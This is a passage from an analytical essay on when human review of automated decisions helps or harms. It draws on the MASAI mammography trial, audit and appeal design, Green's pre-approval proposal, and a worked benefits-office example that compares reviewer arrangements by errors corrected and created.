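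The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The table combines them with detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?* and group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
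|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Sending every mammogram to just one reader would have cut it by 50%, so most mammograms had only one reader.

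Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more of them than standard reading. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that aim, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the fall was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that sensitivity rose with AI.

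Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the expert panel takes as a sign of real benefit. But the trial did not measure how many of them would never have harmed the patient. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on those is unknown. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University.

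MASAI supports reducing human review but not abolishing it, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. In the separate study of two versions of a screening model, the older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5%. With the older version, about 13% of those cancers would have gone unnoticed if nobody had read the lower-scoring mammograms. MASAI also tested the sorting and the marking together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

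Breast screening also makes it unusually easy to find out whether less review does harm, because missed cancers are eventually discovered in both groups and researchers can count them. A bank can't find out in the same way whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

### Audits, appeals and approving the rules

An organisation can also move people away from approving individual cases altogether. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch results across many cases and redesign or retrain the system. They add a third layer in which compliance officers enforce laws and contracts.

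Some failures are much easier to see across many cases. Few doctors in the heart-sound trial noticed that the AI was failing, and Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice. Suppose an AI that reads 1,000 scans a day normally flags about 100 of them and one day flags 50. A doctor who saw ten of those scans would notice nothing, but such a large drop in the daily total would almost never happen by chance.

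An organisation can audit a random sample to find errors the system has made from the start, which a fall in total flags won't reveal. If experts spend 250 hours checking 500 cases, at 30 minutes each, and find 15 errors, the error rate is probably between 2% and 5%. The audit itself corrects few errors, but the organisation can correct many more by looking for the cause. One audited refusal might reveal that the bank's agent reads only three months of statements, and the bank could then reopen every refusal of an applicant with a seasonal income.

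Appeals direct reviewers to cases where someone thinks the decision was wrong. If a system is wrong in 2% of all cases but in 40% of those that people appeal, a reviewer who handles only appeals sees about one error in every two or three cases instead of one in every 50. At an error rate of 40%, review improves accuracy as long as the reviewer is more than 1.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At 2%, the reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely. People who appeal can also supply evidence the system never had.

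Finally, people can approve a rule instead of each decision it produces. At Cigna, the important decision was which diagnoses justified a vitamin D test. A few doctors who spent a day on that question could have affected more patients than a director who signed 121,000 denials. But approving a rule can become a formality too, as it did for many Claude Code users whose rules let almost any command run.

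### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

Green doubts that training and better screens can make human oversight effective, partly because judging a prediction is often harder than making one. He wants government agencies to justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to publish a report that explains why the algorithm is appropriate and gives evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the report.

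Some uses would fail immediately. Green cites arguments that facial recognition and predictive policing violate basic rights no matter how accurate they are. Even if a reviewer corrected every wrong match, that objection would remain, and the review might make the system harder to oppose.

For other systems, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the specific task, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data. The standard is higher when a mistake would do more harm.

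| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

Where people mainly decide, Green would let an algorithm contribute only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps.

The proposal puts responsibility on the officials who choose the system, who can do far more about its faults than a clerk can. But public approval takes time, and meanwhile people remain subject to the old process, which may be worse. The agency also writes its own justification, and a public consultation that nobody reads would be a formality too. Approval also needs to expire, because a report on last year's version is weak evidence about an updated system.

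### The case for removing the reviewer

Green rejects simply removing human oversight of algorithms. But in one cell of his table, he allows a trustworthy algorithm to decide alone when the decision needs little discretion. Removing the reviewer can be the best option in such cases.

Removing human review can reduce errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, there were 200 errors with the system alone and 274 with a reviewer. Removing review also frees the reviewer's time, lets the organisation tell people truthfully how it reached its decision, and leaves no clerk to take the blame.

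Some medical software already works this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which an AI checked 900 people with diabetes for damage to the retina, without a specialist reading the images at the point of care. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, meeting targets set in advance with the US medicines regulator. The trial measured how accurate the software was without a specialist's review, but didn't test whether that review would have improved the results.

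Removing the reviewer is defensible only if something else serves the reviewer's purposes better. A named organisation should accept liability for the system's mistakes and give up the argument that an employee should have caught them. People should be told that software made the decision, and be able to appeal free of charge to someone with the full file, time to read it and the authority to change the result. Michigan's MIDAS system, whose fraud accusations were mostly false, is an example of what can happen without these protections.

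### Discretion, disasters and people who never appeal

An organisation can often automate a fixed rule and still leave room for mercy by letting people ask an official for an exception. The claimant whose child has just died could then ask an official to waive the penalty, provided that the letter told her she could. An organisation shouldn't automate a decision at all when almost every case needs judgement, as when a court decides whether to take a child from its parents.

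Rare disasters are a better reason to keep people involved. A reviewer who adds 74 errors a year would be worth keeping if, once a decade, they stopped a fault that would have caused 10,000 wrong refusals. The Allegheny County screeners protected families from a fault nobody had anticipated. But the reviewer has to notice the fault, and most of the doctors in the heart-sound trial did not. The organisation can test whether its reviewers would notice by simulating a breakdown. It can also set alarms on daily totals, limit how many refusals the system may issue in a day, and give a person on the loop the power to stop the system. If a single mistake could kill someone, those measures may come too late, and the organisation should pay for a review that works.

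The hardest objection is that many people never appeal. If a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 5% of them appeal, the share Cigna expected, even a perfect appeal process corrects 50 refusals and leaves 950 in place. Those who don't appeal may include the people least able to cope with a refusal, such as those who are seriously ill or can't read the letter.

Better letters and free help would raise the number of appeals, but probably not enough, so the organisation also has to look for wrong refusals itself. It can do this by auditing a random sample, reopening similar cases whenever an appeal reveals a shared cause, and automatically sending the most harmful refusals to a person. If it won't pay for any of this, it shouldn't use appeals to justify removing the reviewer.

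### A benefits office that tested its reviewers

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to propose whether to award housing support. The office receives 50,000 applications a year, and audits suggest that the system gets 2,000 of them (4%) wrong. Reviewers spend six minutes on each application, or 5,000 hours a year. In a test with 200 planted errors, they catch 12 (6%). They also overturn 10 of 1,000 correct proposals (1%).

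The office should first decide whether to use the system at all. Eligibility depends mostly on fixed rules about income and rent, and hardship requests can go straight to an official, so deciding eligibility takes little discretion. Audits of earlier years show that staff working without the system got 9% of applications wrong. If that figure were 3%, the office should switch the system off, however good the reviewers are.

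Next, the office should check whether the present review helps. At an error rate of 4%, reviewers must be more than 24 times as likely to overturn a wrong proposal as a right one to correct more errors than they create. These reviewers are only six times as likely, and they correct 120 errors a year while creating 480. Wrong refusals do more harm than wrong awards, so the review could still have been justified if reviewers had mostly turned refusals into awards. But many of the wrong overrides in the log turned awards into refusals, so the office should end the review in its present form.

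The office looks at why reviewers missed the planted errors, to see whether the review can be repaired. It finds that 150 of the 200 errors did not show in the summary on the reviewers' screens, so training people to read the summaries better could never raise the share caught above 25%. The office instead tries a full check, giving some reviewers the original documents and 30 minutes per application. In a second test, they catch 120 of 200 planted errors (60%) and still overturn 1% of correct proposals.

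Fully checking every application would take 25,000 hours, five times what the office has. But the audits show that 1,200 of the system's 2,000 errors are in 8,000 applications from people with irregular incomes or a recent change of address. The table compares the options.

| Arrangement | Hours a year | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-minute review of every application | 5,000 | 120 | 480 | 2,360 |
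| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Full check of the 8,000 riskiest | 4,000 | 720 | 68 | 1,348 |
| Full check of every application | 25,000 | 1,200 | 480 | 1,280 |

Checking the other 42,000 applications would take another 21,000 hours and reduce errors by only 68, so the office should give the 8,000 riskiest a full check and let the system decide the rest, if the law permits. In the EU, the office would probably need legislation that authorises solely automated refusals. It would still have 1,000 hours for audits and appeals, enough for 2,000 cases at 30 minutes each. The audits should focus on automated refusals, because many of the people wrongly refused won't appeal.

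In its letters, the office should explain which decisions software made, state that the office is responsible for them, and tell people how to reach a person. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop automating decisions. For example, it could suspend automatic refusals if audits find that more than 4% are wrong. It could also repeat the seeded-error test after every major update.

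If the full check had also caught only 6% of planted errors, the office would have had no reason to keep reviewers on the 8,000 riskiest applications either. The system gets 15% of those wrong, so in that case the office should find out whether staff make fewer mistakes when they decide those applications without the system.
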